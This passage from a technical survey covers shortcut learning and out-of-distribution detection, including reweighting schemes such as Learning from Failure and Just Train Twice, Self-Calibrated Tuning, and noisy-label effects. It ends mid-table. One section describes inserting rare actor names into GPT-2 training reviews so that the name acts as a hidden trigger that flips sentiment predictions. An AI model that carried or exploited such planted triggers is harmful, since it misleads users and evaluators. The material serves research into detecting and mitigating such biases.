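| Network and score | OOD data | Without DCAC | With DCAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ASH-S | Four distant datasets | 22.81 | 16.26 |
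| CLIP, CSP | Four distant datasets | 17.51 | 14.32 |
| ResNet-50, confidence | NINCO | 75.94 | 70.58 |
| ResNet-50, confidence | SSB-hard | 84.54 | 74.49 |

Detection improved in every case, but confidence still accepted over 70% of the OOD images that resembled ImageNet.

Separate caches for each class also worked better than one large shared cache when the type of OOD image changed during the test. Wu and colleagues attribute this to class-conditional bias in the OOD data. The model tends to assign landscape photographs, for example, to a few scenery-related classes. These photographs can fill a shared cache, but with separate caches they take up only the space for those classes.

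Wu and colleagues explain the resemblance among the errors by citing earlier evidence that networks rely on backgrounds. They did not vary the backgrounds in their own experiments, so their results support the resemblance but not this explanation. For CLIP, they suggest another cause, that some images are unexpectedly close to the text description of a class they do not resemble.

DCAC also depends on finding uncertain examples. It performed erratically on the first few batches of 512 images, while the caches were filling. If a shortcut made the network confident about every input that contained it, none of those inputs would pass the entropy test, and the caches would hold nothing similar to them. DCAC would also lower the score of an in-distribution minority example if it shared a background with cached OOD images. Wu and colleagues tested neither situation.

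### Actor names in film reviews

A rare cue can still cause errors. In the ten-class example, if the cue appeared in 0.95% of class A and 0.01% of the others, the probability of A given the cue would still be 0.91. Rarity matters only because the network has fewer examples to learn the association from.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested rare cues in text. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to label two-sentence excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In the training data, they inserted a "Good" actor's name into a few positive reviews and a "Bad" actor's name into a few negative ones. They then tested the model on three versions of each review, which named the original actor, the Good actor or the Bad actor. The table shows accuracy after training with the names in 0.3% of the reviews, averaged over four pairs of actors.

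| True sentiment | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.78% | 84.09% | 54.30% |
| Negative | 33.43% | 69.91% | 87.41% |

The Good actor's name made the model misclassify two thirds of the negative reviews. It also raised accuracy on positive reviews, so an average over both classes would hide much of the drop in accuracy on negative ones. With the Good actor's name in every review, overall accuracy would be 65%, compared with 77% for the original names.

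How often the names appeared in training made a large difference. The next table gives accuracy on negative reviews, calculated from the results for the individual models.

| Share of training reviews with the name | Original actor | Good actor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 75.5% | 74.8% |
| 0.03% | 74.9% | 73.2% |
| 0.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

At 0.1%, the average does not show how much the results differed between actors. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for two of the four Good actors and by less than one point for the other two. At 1%, the actor's name outweighed nearly everything else in the review.

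An imperfect association also reduced accuracy. When 80% of the reviews with a given name had the matching sentiment, and the name appeared in 0.1% of the training data, accuracy on reviews with the opposite sentiment fell by 4 percentage points.

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads in the model's last layers. Attention heads move information between words, and these responded strongly to the actor's name and pushed the output towards the associated label. Disabling them reduced the average loss of accuracy on contradictory reviews from about 30 percentage points to 6 and barely changed accuracy on reviews with their original names.

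The study measured accuracy, not confidence, so it does not show directly that the errors were confident. Many probably were, because the heads acted on the difference between the two labels' logits, which determines both the predicted label and the confidence.

### Shortcuts, imbalance and similarity

Errors can collect in one class without any shortcut. In the ten-class example, an unfamiliar picture could get a confidence of 0.91 for class A for three different reasons:

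| Cause | How the confidence reaches 0.91 | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Attached shortcut | The picture has a cue that is 95 times as common in A as in any other class | Removing the cue from the picture |
| Class imbalance | A makes up 91% of the training data, and the picture gives no evidence for any class | Correcting for class frequencies |
| Real similarity | The object's shape is 95 times as likely under A as under any other class | Learning features that distinguish the object from A |

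Class imbalance normally biases networks towards the common classes. Miao, Pang and colleagues (2023) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* that networks trained on a few large classes and many small ones often assigned OOD inputs to the large classes with high confidence, and also tended to treat pictures from the small classes as OOD. Feng, Ge and colleagues (2025) address both errors in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* by training the large and small classes differently.

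Imbalance cannot explain the main errors in the grape or film-review experiments, because mosaic virus was the rarest grape disease and the film reviews were half positive and half negative. Replacing only the actor's name in the reviews changed the predictions, which is direct evidence of a shortcut. Wang had no known cue to remove from the pictures of other crops, so a shortcut and a general similarity both remain possible. The same is true of the surgical graspers, because Gutbrod and colleagues did not separate the possible causes.

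Correcting for class frequencies does not always help, even when the training data are unbalanced. Miao and colleagues tested logit adjustment, which compensates for how common each class is, on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. The adjustment lowered FPR95 from 41.1 to 36.5 in networks trained to assign pictures from outside the dataset to an extra "outlier" class. FPR95 stayed at about 53 in networks trained instead to give such pictures equal probabilities for all classes.

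An outlier class may also fail when an unfamiliar object resembles a trained class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as example outliers. The network correctly classified bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups. It was much less accurate on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

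## Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice: reweighting by mistakes

When a classifier is in use, a confident error looks just like a correct prediction. During training the label is known, so the error shows up as a low true-class probability, p_y. If a network has learned only that cows stand on grass, most of the training pictures it gets wrong are minority examples. Several training schemes therefore treat a mistake as evidence that an example contradicts a shortcut and give that example more weight, without needing labels for the shortcut in the training data.

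### A network biased on purpose

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) observed in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn than the core feature. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training pictures, then tested networks on pictures in which colour and digit were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit were right 50% of the time, compared with 96% after training on unbiased pictures. Networks trained to name the colour were right almost 100% of the time after either kind of training, even though the digit was an equally good clue to the colour in the biased pictures.

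When colour was the shortcut, the loss on majority examples quickly fell towards zero. The loss on minority examples rose at first and began to fall only when the majority loss was almost gone. Early in training, then, a low p_y marks out the minority examples. Learning from Failure (LfF) prolongs this period by training two networks side by side. For each batch of examples:

1. It updates a biased model using generalised cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that favours examples the model already classifies well.
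2. It computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss of both models on each example, L_B for the biased model and L_D for the debiased one.
3. It gives each example the weight W = L_B / (L_B + L_D).
4. It updates the debiased model using ordinary cross-entropy multiplied by W.

The debiased model is the one to use afterwards. The biased model serves only to set the weights.

Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu had introduced GCE in 2018 for training on data with wrong labels. Its formula is

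GCE = (1 − p_y^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy, −log p_y. The derivative of GCE with respect to p_y is −p_y^(q−1), which equals p_y^q times −1/p_y, the derivative of −log p_y. The gradient of GCE is therefore the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_y^q, so examples with a low p_y lose most of their influence.

The table shows the effect for q = 0.7. As in the XOR network, the gradient of an example's cross-entropy loss with respect to the output has magnitude 1 − p_y.

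| | p_y = 0.9 (majority) | p_y = 0.1 (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor p_y^q | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| Push with cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Push with GCE | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In the XOR network with λ = 0.1, nine majority examples balanced one minority example at a confidence of 0.90, and the shortcut stopped growing. With GCE, the nine majority examples push with a total strength of 0.84 against 0.18, so the shortcut keeps growing. Setting the two sides equal for a model that uses only the shortcut gives the margin at which it stops:

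γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ) / (1 − q)

For λ = 0.1 and q = 0.7, this is 7.3 instead of 2.2. The model still gets 10% of its predictions wrong, but its confidence is now 0.9993. These figures come from the formula, not from an experiment.

Nam and colleagues deliberately strengthen a shortcut by down-weighting misclassified examples. Any other training rule that gives less influence to examples with a low p_y, including some gates made for OOD detection, also pushes the network toward the shortcut.

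On the coloured digits, ordinary training reached about 50% accuracy on minority examples, while the biased model stayed close to guessing. LfF needs this extra bias. When Nam and colleagues trained the biased model with GCE, the debiased model reached 74.0% accuracy on unbiased pictures. With ordinary cross-entropy, it reached 49.9%, no better than without reweighting.

Suppose the biased model gives p_y = 0.99 to majority examples and 0.01 to minority examples, while the debiased model still gives both 0.5. The majority examples get a weight of 0.014 and the minority examples 0.87. If minority examples make up 1% of the data, their share of the total weight rises from 1% to 38%.

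The next table gives accuracy on unbiased coloured digits. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Ming and colleagues also tested, requires a colour label for every training image.

| Minority share λ | Ordinary training | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

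### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) introduced a simpler procedure in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). JTT first trains an ordinary network for a limited number of passes and lists the training examples it misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a final network on all the data, repeating each example in the error set a fixed number of times. JTT uses no special loss and keeps the first network biased by stopping its training early.

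Liu and colleagues tested JTT on two image datasets and two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the model must decide how two sentences are related, and the shortcut is negation words such as "never", which suggest a contradiction. In CivilComments, the model must recognise toxic comments, and the shortcut is mentions of particular demographic groups. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LfF | JTT | Group DRO |
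|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 47.2% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. But it lowered overall accuracy, for example from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. These results cover only accuracy, not OOD detection. Group DRO barely improved OOD detection in the experiments of Ming and colleagues, so a large gain in worst-group accuracy does not necessarily produce a better detector.

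The error set is a much less precise list of minority examples than JTT's results might suggest. On Waterbirds, it contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19% of the set. The published rates imply that about half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, which are majority examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause, since only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set reduced worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's success comes from correcting that imbalance. Replacing every picture in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%), so JTT's performance depends on how much weight each group gets rather than on which pictures are upweighted.

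JTT also works better if the error set stays the same. When Liu and colleagues updated the set with the final network's mistakes every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% for updates every 50 passes. They do not establish why. Minority examples may drop out of the set as soon as the final network classifies them correctly, after which the network starts misclassifying them again.

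### A small network as the detector

The first network's size can also limit what it learns. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that if a tiny network can master an example of a difficult task, it has probably found a shortcut. They trained a network with a single layer of four filters before its output layer, then trained a much larger network with each example weighted by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the small network's probability for the correct label. An example with p_y = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, and one with p_y = 0.1 gets 0.9.

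The experiment covered all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In 30% of the training pictures, a three-pixel line revealed the class, red for one and blue for the other. The rest had no line. This is easier than Waterbirds because, although no training picture carried the wrong line, the larger network had plenty of pictures without a line to learn the objects from.

Dagaev and colleagues then tried to predict from an example's weight alone whether its picture contained a line. They were right for 91.5% of pictures using weights from the small network, but for only 70.0% using weights from a network as large as the final one. That is no better than always answering "no line", since 70% of the pictures had none. The large network had presumably learned the ordinary pictures too, so its p_y was high with or without the line.

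Weights from the small network made the large network more accurate on test pictures with the other class's line, but slightly less accurate on pictures with the right one. High accuracy from the small network may also be a sign that the large one is relying on a shortcut. On another set of coloured digits, a linear classifier came within three percentage points of a 56-layer network, which was 99.9% accurate. Without the colours, the 56-layer network's accuracy fell to 38%.

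### When the first model learns the exceptions

All these schemes rely on the first model getting the minority examples wrong. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, give the precise weight each example needs to cancel a shortcut's correlation with the label, which is one divided by the probability of the example's label given the shortcut. For λ = 0.1, a majority example gets a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and a minority example gets 1/0.1 = 10, so nine majority examples weigh as much as one minority example.

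Computing this probability requires knowing the shortcut, so Do and colleagues instead weight examples by 1/p_y from a biased model trained with GCE. They cap the weight, because GCE can drive p_y on minority examples almost to zero. On coloured digits with λ = 0.005, the cap that gave the highest accuracy on minority examples was 200, close to the theoretical ratio of 0.995/0.005 = 199.

The approximation holds only while the biased model uses nothing but the shortcut. If the model also learns the core feature or memorises the exceptions, p_y rises for those exceptions and their extra weight disappears. The table shows this process for one minority example. For LfF, the debiased model's p_y on that example is assumed to be 0.5.

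| Scheme | p_y = 0.1 | p_y = 0.6 | p_y = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT (two classes) | In the error set | Not in the error set | Not in the error set |
| LfF weight | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small-network weight, 1 − p_y | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Statistical weight, 1/p_y | 10 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

Memorisation is the more misleading of the two causes, because the model still misclassifies new minority examples. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier memorised all its exceptions, so its error set would have been empty. On Waterbirds, JTT worked best when the identification network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worst-group accuracy was lower with many fewer or many more.

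The best time to stop biased training varies widely. The table shows how many passes worked best for Do and colleagues. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the shortcut is a type of image corruption that usually accompanies a particular class.

| Dataset | λ = 0.5% | λ = 1% | λ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 10 | 10 | 1–2 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 100–160 | 60–160 | 20 |
| CelebA | 160 | 160 | 160 |

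On coloured digits with λ = 5%, the biased model classified about 90% of the test pictures correctly after only ten passes, although nine tenths of those pictures contradicted the shortcut. GCE had delayed the model from learning the digits but had not prevented it.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reduces the dependence on a single stopping point by averaging each example's loss over the whole of training. It also uses mistakes to choose a small training set instead of to set weights:

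1. It trains a biased model and, after each pass, gives every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss). An example at the median gets 0.37, and one at three times the median gets 0.05.
2. It freezes the biased model and trains a core model, adding the logarithms of the biased model's probabilities to the core model's outputs.
3. It averages each example's loss under each model, which gives separate scores for the difficulty of the shortcut and of the core feature.
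4. It selects examples with a high shortcut score first, then fills the remaining places with low-scoring ones that cover the range of core difficulty.

The second step makes the core model learn mostly from exceptions. Suppose the biased model gives a camel on grass probabilities of 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "camel". Its log-probability for "cow" is then higher by log 9 ≈ 2.2, so the core model's log-probability for "camel" must be higher by more than 2.2 for the combined answer to be right. For a cow on grass, the biased model already makes the combined answer right, so the core model learns little.

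An ordinary network trained on the selected tenth of the Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% after class-balanced training on all of it. For coloured digits with λ = 0.005, the figures were 83.4% and 56.6%. Training on a random tenth gave only 62.2% on Waterbirds and 1.8% on the digits. JTT's results, 86.0% on Waterbirds and 74.0% on the digits, are less directly comparable because they come from other publications with different training settings. An example that the biased model memorises late should still have a high average loss, but the paper's accuracy figures do not measure this advantage separately.

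### An unstable biased model

Published results for LfF vary widely. For coloured digits with λ = 0.005, Do and colleagues found accuracies of 52.5% and 63.9% in two studies and 90.3% and 91.4% in two others. The higher figures came from convolutional networks with batch normalisation, a layer that keeps activations on a similar scale.

When Do and colleagues ran LfF without this layer, the biased model's cross-entropy loss jumped into the hundreds for both majority and minority examples and never recovered. The weights of majority examples then rose close to 1, when they should have been close to 0, and the debiased model became less accurate. They suspect that GCE fits the model so closely to the majority that a rare minority example can trigger a huge update.

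They also found that as the biased model trained, it classified more minority examples correctly, yet its average cross-entropy loss on them rose. They attribute this to the remaining errors becoming more extreme. At p_y = 0.001 and q = 0.7, GCE keeps less than 1% of an example's ordinary gradient, so almost nothing stops its p_y from falling further.

In some tests, LfF did worse than ordinary training. On CelebA with λ = 5%, its accuracy was 80.2%, against 86.4% without reweighting. On a set of action photographs in which the place is a clue to the action, its accuracy was 62.1%, against 68.5% without reweighting.

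### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues chose the stopping time and the size of the extra weight by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires labels for the shortcut. The next table shows worst-group accuracy when they instead chose the settings with the best average accuracy.

| | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
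|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Both schemes then fell below the 72.6% and 47.2% of ordinary training, although those baselines were tuned on the worst group. Average accuracy is a poor guide because majority examples dominate it, and it tends to favour longer training with weaker regularisation, which also leads the first model to memorise the exceptions.

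JTT can work with few shortcut labels. With 119 labelled validation images, a tenth of the usual number, it still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds, but with half as many it fell to 76.0%. Identifying the shortcut is harder than labelling it, so Puli and colleagues also compared methods without any shortcut labels, even for validation. Their losses that penalise large margins beat both ordinary training and the two-stage schemes in every such test.

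### No exceptions to up-weight

If the shortcut predicts the correct label for every training example, reweighting cannot help. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, a model that used only the X-ray view would make no mistakes on the training images. Nam and colleagues state that they assume minority examples exist. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) object in *Shortcut Invariance* that this assumption often fails in medicine, where hospitals that contribute different cases also use different equipment.

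When a dataset has several shortcuts, a group can be empty even if each shortcut has exceptions. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial cues, such as a coloured border. Each cue matched the label 95% of the time. If the exceptions are independent, all four cues mislead in about six pictures in a million (0.05⁴), so the training set of 8,000 probably contained none. JTT's worst-group accuracy was 0.2%, and even group DRO reached only 34.4%.

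Alavi's alternative, PEEL, creates the missing exceptions by editing pictures, such as by replacing a background or removing a watermark, while keeping the label. It measures how much each type of edit changes the network's logits, checks a sample of the edits for damage to the object, and retrains the network on edited pictures. It reached 71.3% on the cats and dogs.

One version uses mistakes to identify the shortcut instead of to decide which examples get more weight. It compares pictures that the network misclassifies, or barely gets right, with those it classifies correctly by the largest margins. Language and vision models describe the differences, and the procedure tests each suggested cue by editing it.

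The table compares worst-group accuracies. Exact edits use the benchmark's own components, such as the original bird on a new background, while generated edits come from an image model. In the Spawrious benchmark, the location suggests the class.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.6% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 71.2% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
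| CelebA | 44.8% | 49.8% | Not available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 53.7% | Not available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 26.6% | Not available | 46.5% |

Exact edits work far better than reweighting, but they exist only for artificial datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, generated edits did about as well as JTT. Many left the shortcut in place, and only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits switched the background type.

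Correcting one shortcut can also increase the errors caused by another. On UrbanCars, JTT removed the accuracy gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects beside the car to 16.4 points. Alavi explains this pattern with a linear model that adds the strength of each cue pointing to the correct class and subtracts the strength of each misleading cue. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, the background 4 and the object 2. If only the object misleads, the score is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, and the prediction is correct. Once the network ignores the background, the score is 1 − 2 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. When both cues mislead, ignoring the background raises the score from −5 to −1, so the worst group still improves. The proof covers training on edited pictures, not reweighting, but the UrbanCars result is consistent with it.

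Pal and colleagues try to avoid using exceptions or edits. Their method compresses each picture into a list of numbers and measures how strongly each number correlates with the label. During training, it adds the most random noise to the most strongly correlated numbers and penalises the classifier if its output changes. This assumes that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. If the opposite were true, the method would make the classifier less sensitive to the core feature. We cannot tell which is true from the training data alone because, as Alavi points out, two causal explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature is reliable.

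### Wrong labels look like exceptions

A cow on grass, mislabelled "camel", has the same low p_y as a real camel on grass. Nam and colleagues note that networks learn minority examples late, just as they do examples with random labels. GCE reduces the influence of examples the model gets wrong, which is why it was useful against wrong labels and also why it strengthens a shortcut.

A small error rate can be enough to swamp the minority. Take 10,000 pictures of two classes, with λ = 0.01 and 2% of the labels wrong in both groups. A model that uses only the shortcut misclassifies 98 correctly labelled minority examples and 198 mislabelled majority examples, so two thirds of its error set is mislabelled. Now give the error set a weight of 99, which would balance the groups if all the labels were right:

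| Rule | Agreement with the labels before reweighting | Agreement after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature | 98% | 50% |
| Shortcut | 97% | 25% |
| Opposite of the shortcut | 3% | 75% |

The reweighted data no longer favour the core feature. The best of the three rules is to predict the class that the shortcut is evidence against. This is a worst case, since a real first model also uses the core feature and a smaller weight does less harm. However, the two kinds of example cannot be distinguished by p_y alone.

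Some wrong labels do harm without entering the error set. If an edit turns a waterbird on water into a landbird but keeps the label "waterbird", the water background still agrees with the label, so the example stays out of the error set. A genuine minority example also shows a landbird on water but has the label "landbird", so a network that fits the mislabelled picture must get the genuine one wrong. In a simulation by Alavi with a linear classifier and otherwise perfect data, one such mislabelled example in 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Regularisation made the classifier more tolerant of these examples.

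Deep networks were less brittle but still sensitive to faulty edits. On bird photographs with both a background and a watermark as shortcuts, Alavi corrected only the background and made 5% of the edits faulty, which lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. In a separate run of the full procedure, one candidate edit replaced the bird itself with one of the other class. PEEL discarded that type of edit after a check found all 50 samples faulty. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the check and 85.6% without it.

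## Self-calibrated tuning and other gates based on confidence

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice give extra weight to training examples that a model gets wrong. Many gates instead give an example more influence when the model's output on it looks reliable. Such a gate reduces the influence of a confident error if it uses the true-class probability, p_y, which is low for these errors, but not if it uses confidence, which is high. Using p_y requires a correct label.

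### Six rules applied to the same errors

For example, a model might use only the background to classify 1,000 training images, half of cows and half of camels, with λ = 0.1. As in the XOR network, its confidence is then 1 − λ = 0.9 on every image. It classifies 900 images correctly, with a p_y of 0.9, and 100 wrongly, with a p_y of 0.1.

| Rule | Total weight of the 900 correct images | Total weight of the 100 errors | Errors' share |
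|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Admit if confidence is at least 0.8 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Weight by confidence | 810 | 90 | 10% |
| Admit if p_y is at least 0.5 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Weight by p_y | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Weight by 1 − p_y | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Changing the confidence threshold does not help, because a threshold of 0.95 would block all 1,000 images. A limit on entropy, or any other rule that depends only on the model's output, has the same problem.

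A confidence gate can work once the model has partly learned the core feature, as in the earlier calculation where a threshold of 0.8 caught every error.

### How Self-Calibrated Tuning works

*Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a gate that uses p_y. Self-Calibrated Tuning (SCT) adapts CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Training leaves the network fixed and changes only a few vectors that replace the words around the class name.

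SCT builds on an earlier method, LoCoOp, which uses the backgrounds of training images as examples of OOD content:

1. CLIP computes features for the whole image and for each patch in a grid. It converts their similarity to the class descriptions into class probabilities.
2. LoCoOp treats a patch as background if the correct label is not among its K most probable classes. On ImageNet, K is 200 out of 1,000.
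3. LoCoOp trains on the whole image with cross-entropy, L_class. It adds a penalty, L_OOD, which is the negative entropy of the background patches' class probabilities. Minimising this penalty moves the probabilities towards equal values for all classes.

SCT multiplies each part of the loss by a different function of p_y:

L = (1 − p_y) × L_class + w × p_y × L_OOD

The constant w is 0.4 with one training image per class and 0.2 with 16. An image with p_y = 0.9 keeps a tenth of its classification loss and nine tenths of its background penalty. At p_y = 0.1, the fractions reverse.

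The gate is there because many of the patches LoCoOp selects show part of the object. Yu and colleagues call these patches "spurious" OOD features, but they do not mean "spurious" in the sense of a shortcut. In their examples, the selection got worse as p_y fell. They also trained LoCoOp separately on the images with the highest and the lowest p_y in each class, and the low-p_y images produced a worse OOD detector. This experiment does not isolate the effect of the patches, because images with a low p_y may also be harder to classify or have wrong labels.

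The table shows average FPR95 for CLIP trained on ImageNet and tested on four OOD datasets.

| Parts of the loss with a gate | One image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (LoCoOp) | 34.94 | 29.47 |
| Classification only | 31.14 | 29.30 |
| Background penalty only | 31.90 | 28.94 |
| Both (SCT) | 31.09 | 26.47 |

With one image per class, gating either part alone gave most of the improvement, but with 16, only gating both gave a large gain. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 93.10% to 93.37% with 16 images per class. The choice of formula mattered little, since powers, logarithms and trigonometric functions of p_y all gave an FPR95 between 27.06% and 27.34%. Yu and colleagues chose the linear version for simplicity and acknowledge having no theoretical analysis of why it works.

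### Gates and alternatives since 2024

*Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses p_y to decide how many patches to treat as background, taking more from images with a higher p_y. A confident error has a low p_y, so it still contributes little to the background penalty, as in SCT.

Other methods do not use this gate. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) penalises background features whose length exceeds a fixed limit, without weighting the penalty by p_y. The penalty is meant to reduce overconfidence on OOD images that share a background with the training data. *GP-Adapter* (2026) adds a Gaussian process to CLIP as a separate model of uncertainty. Combining it with LoCoOp gave the best average OOD detection in the paper's tests.

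SCT did worse in a later comparison. *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 30.57 for SCT on ImageNet with eight images per class, whereas Yu and colleagues reported 27.93 with only four. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SCT reached 12.50, close to the 11.60 of the newer method, SubCoOp.

### A camel on grass under SCT

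SCT's loss gives confident errors a large weight in its classification term and a small weight in its background penalty. In the example with 1,000 images, the 100 errors carry 50% of the weight in the first term but only 1.2% in the second.

The classification part should weaken the shortcut. If we treat its weight as a constant at each training step, each example pushes on the output with strength (1 − p_y)² instead of 1 − p_y. A model that uses only the shortcut then settles at the confidence ψ where the two groups balance:

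(1 − λ)(1 − ψ)² = λψ²

For λ = 0.1, ψ is 0.75 instead of 0.90. The model is less overconfident about its errors, but its correct predictions also have a confidence of 0.75, so a detector still cannot tell them from the errors.

SCT's weighting of the background penalty may preserve the shortcut. Suppose that there are only two classes and that a patch counts as background if its most probable class is not the correct label. If the model classifies grass patches as "cow", the method does not select them in a picture of a cow, because the label is correct, but it does select them in a picture of a camel. The penalty would then train the model to treat grass as evidence for neither class. But p_y is only 0.1 for the camel picture, so SCT applies only a tenth of the penalty. The gate therefore weakens the penalty on the pictures where it would do most to remove the shortcut.

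This is an inference from the formula. Yu and colleagues evaluated SCT on standard OOD datasets, not on data with a known shortcut. CLIP also learned a lot about animals before this training, so it would rarely rely on grass alone.

### What weighting by p_y leaves in place

Suppose a gate multiplies the classification loss by p_y, again treated as a constant at each step. The push from each example becomes p_y(1 − p_y), which is 0.09 whether p_y is 0.9 or 0.1. The 900 majority examples strengthen the shortcut with a total push of 81, and the 100 minority examples weaken it with a total push of 9. The ratio stays at nine to one however confident the model becomes, so the shortcut never stops growing. This gate is the extreme case of generalised cross-entropy, with q = 1.

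Reducing the errors' share of the weight from 10% to 1.2% therefore helps only if the errors supply bad training signals, such as wrongly selected patches. When a minority example has a correct label, the gate removes evidence that could correct the shortcut. The majority examples from which the model learns the shortcut keep nearly all their weight.

No published study appears to have tested a p_y gate for OOD detection on confident errors caused by a known shortcut. Nam and colleagues came closest with their biased model, in which generalised cross-entropy strengthened the colour shortcut. The conclusion that SCT would miss or worsen such errors is therefore still an inference.

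A wrong label can also make p_y high when it should be low. Suppose 10 of the 100 minority images have wrong labels that match the background, such as a camel on grass labelled "cow". If the model's outputs stay the same, each of these images has a p_y of 0.9, so their total weight is 9. The other 90 minority images have correct labels and a p_y of 0.1 each, so their total weight is also 9, the same as that of the 10 mislabelled images.

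In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) measured how training with wrong labels affects OOD detection. They replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and compared several training methods, using nearest-neighbour distances as the OOD score. Co-teaching and DivideMix favour examples with a small loss, and therefore a high p_y. In Co-teaching, two networks select examples for each other. DivideMix keeps the remaining examples but treats their labels as unreliable.

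| Training method | FPR95 with 10% wrong labels | FPR95 with 50% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, no gate | 33.84 | 49.70 |
| Co-teaching | 75.81 | 83.65 |
| DivideMix | 56.21 | 38.82 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 20.23 | 39.89 |

Co-teaching made OOD detection much worse at both noise levels, while generalised cross-entropy improved it. Al Azad and Ibrahim argue that methods for handling wrong labels mainly correct the class probabilities, whereas distance-based detection depends on the internal features. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the gate, because the methods also differ in other ways. The wrong labels were random, so the results do not show what happens when wrong labels agree with a shortcut.

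### When the label is the model's own prediction

In self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on those pseudo-labels. Each label is the model's predicted class, so p_y is the model's confidence and a p_y gate becomes a confidence gate. If the background-only model labels the 1,000 images, it labels every picture with grass "cow" and every picture with sand "camel". Its pseudo-labels have a minority share of zero, because every exception gets the label that matches its background.

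*MAST* (Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) uses self-training to find animal sounds in recordings from rainforests and bird habitats. A detector trained on a small amount of expert-labelled audio marks sounds in unlabelled recordings and keeps the marks above a confidence threshold. The next detector trains on these recordings, with each clip's detection loss weighted by the average confidence of its marks, and then trains again on the expert labels.

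Xu and colleagues prove that weighting by confidence reduces the share of wrong labels, under one assumption. Let s_i be the confidence of pseudo-label i and ε(s_i) the probability that it is wrong. If ε falls as s rises, then

(sum of s_i × ε(s_i)) / (sum of s_i) ≤ (sum of ε(s_i)) / n

The left side is the weighted error rate, and the right side is the unweighted average over n pseudo-labels. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality, which applies when one list rises as the other falls. If both lists rise together, the inequality reverses. The next table shows this for two pseudo-labels with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5.

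| How error changes with confidence | Error probability at 0.9 | Error probability at 0.5 | Unweighted error rate | Weighted error rate |
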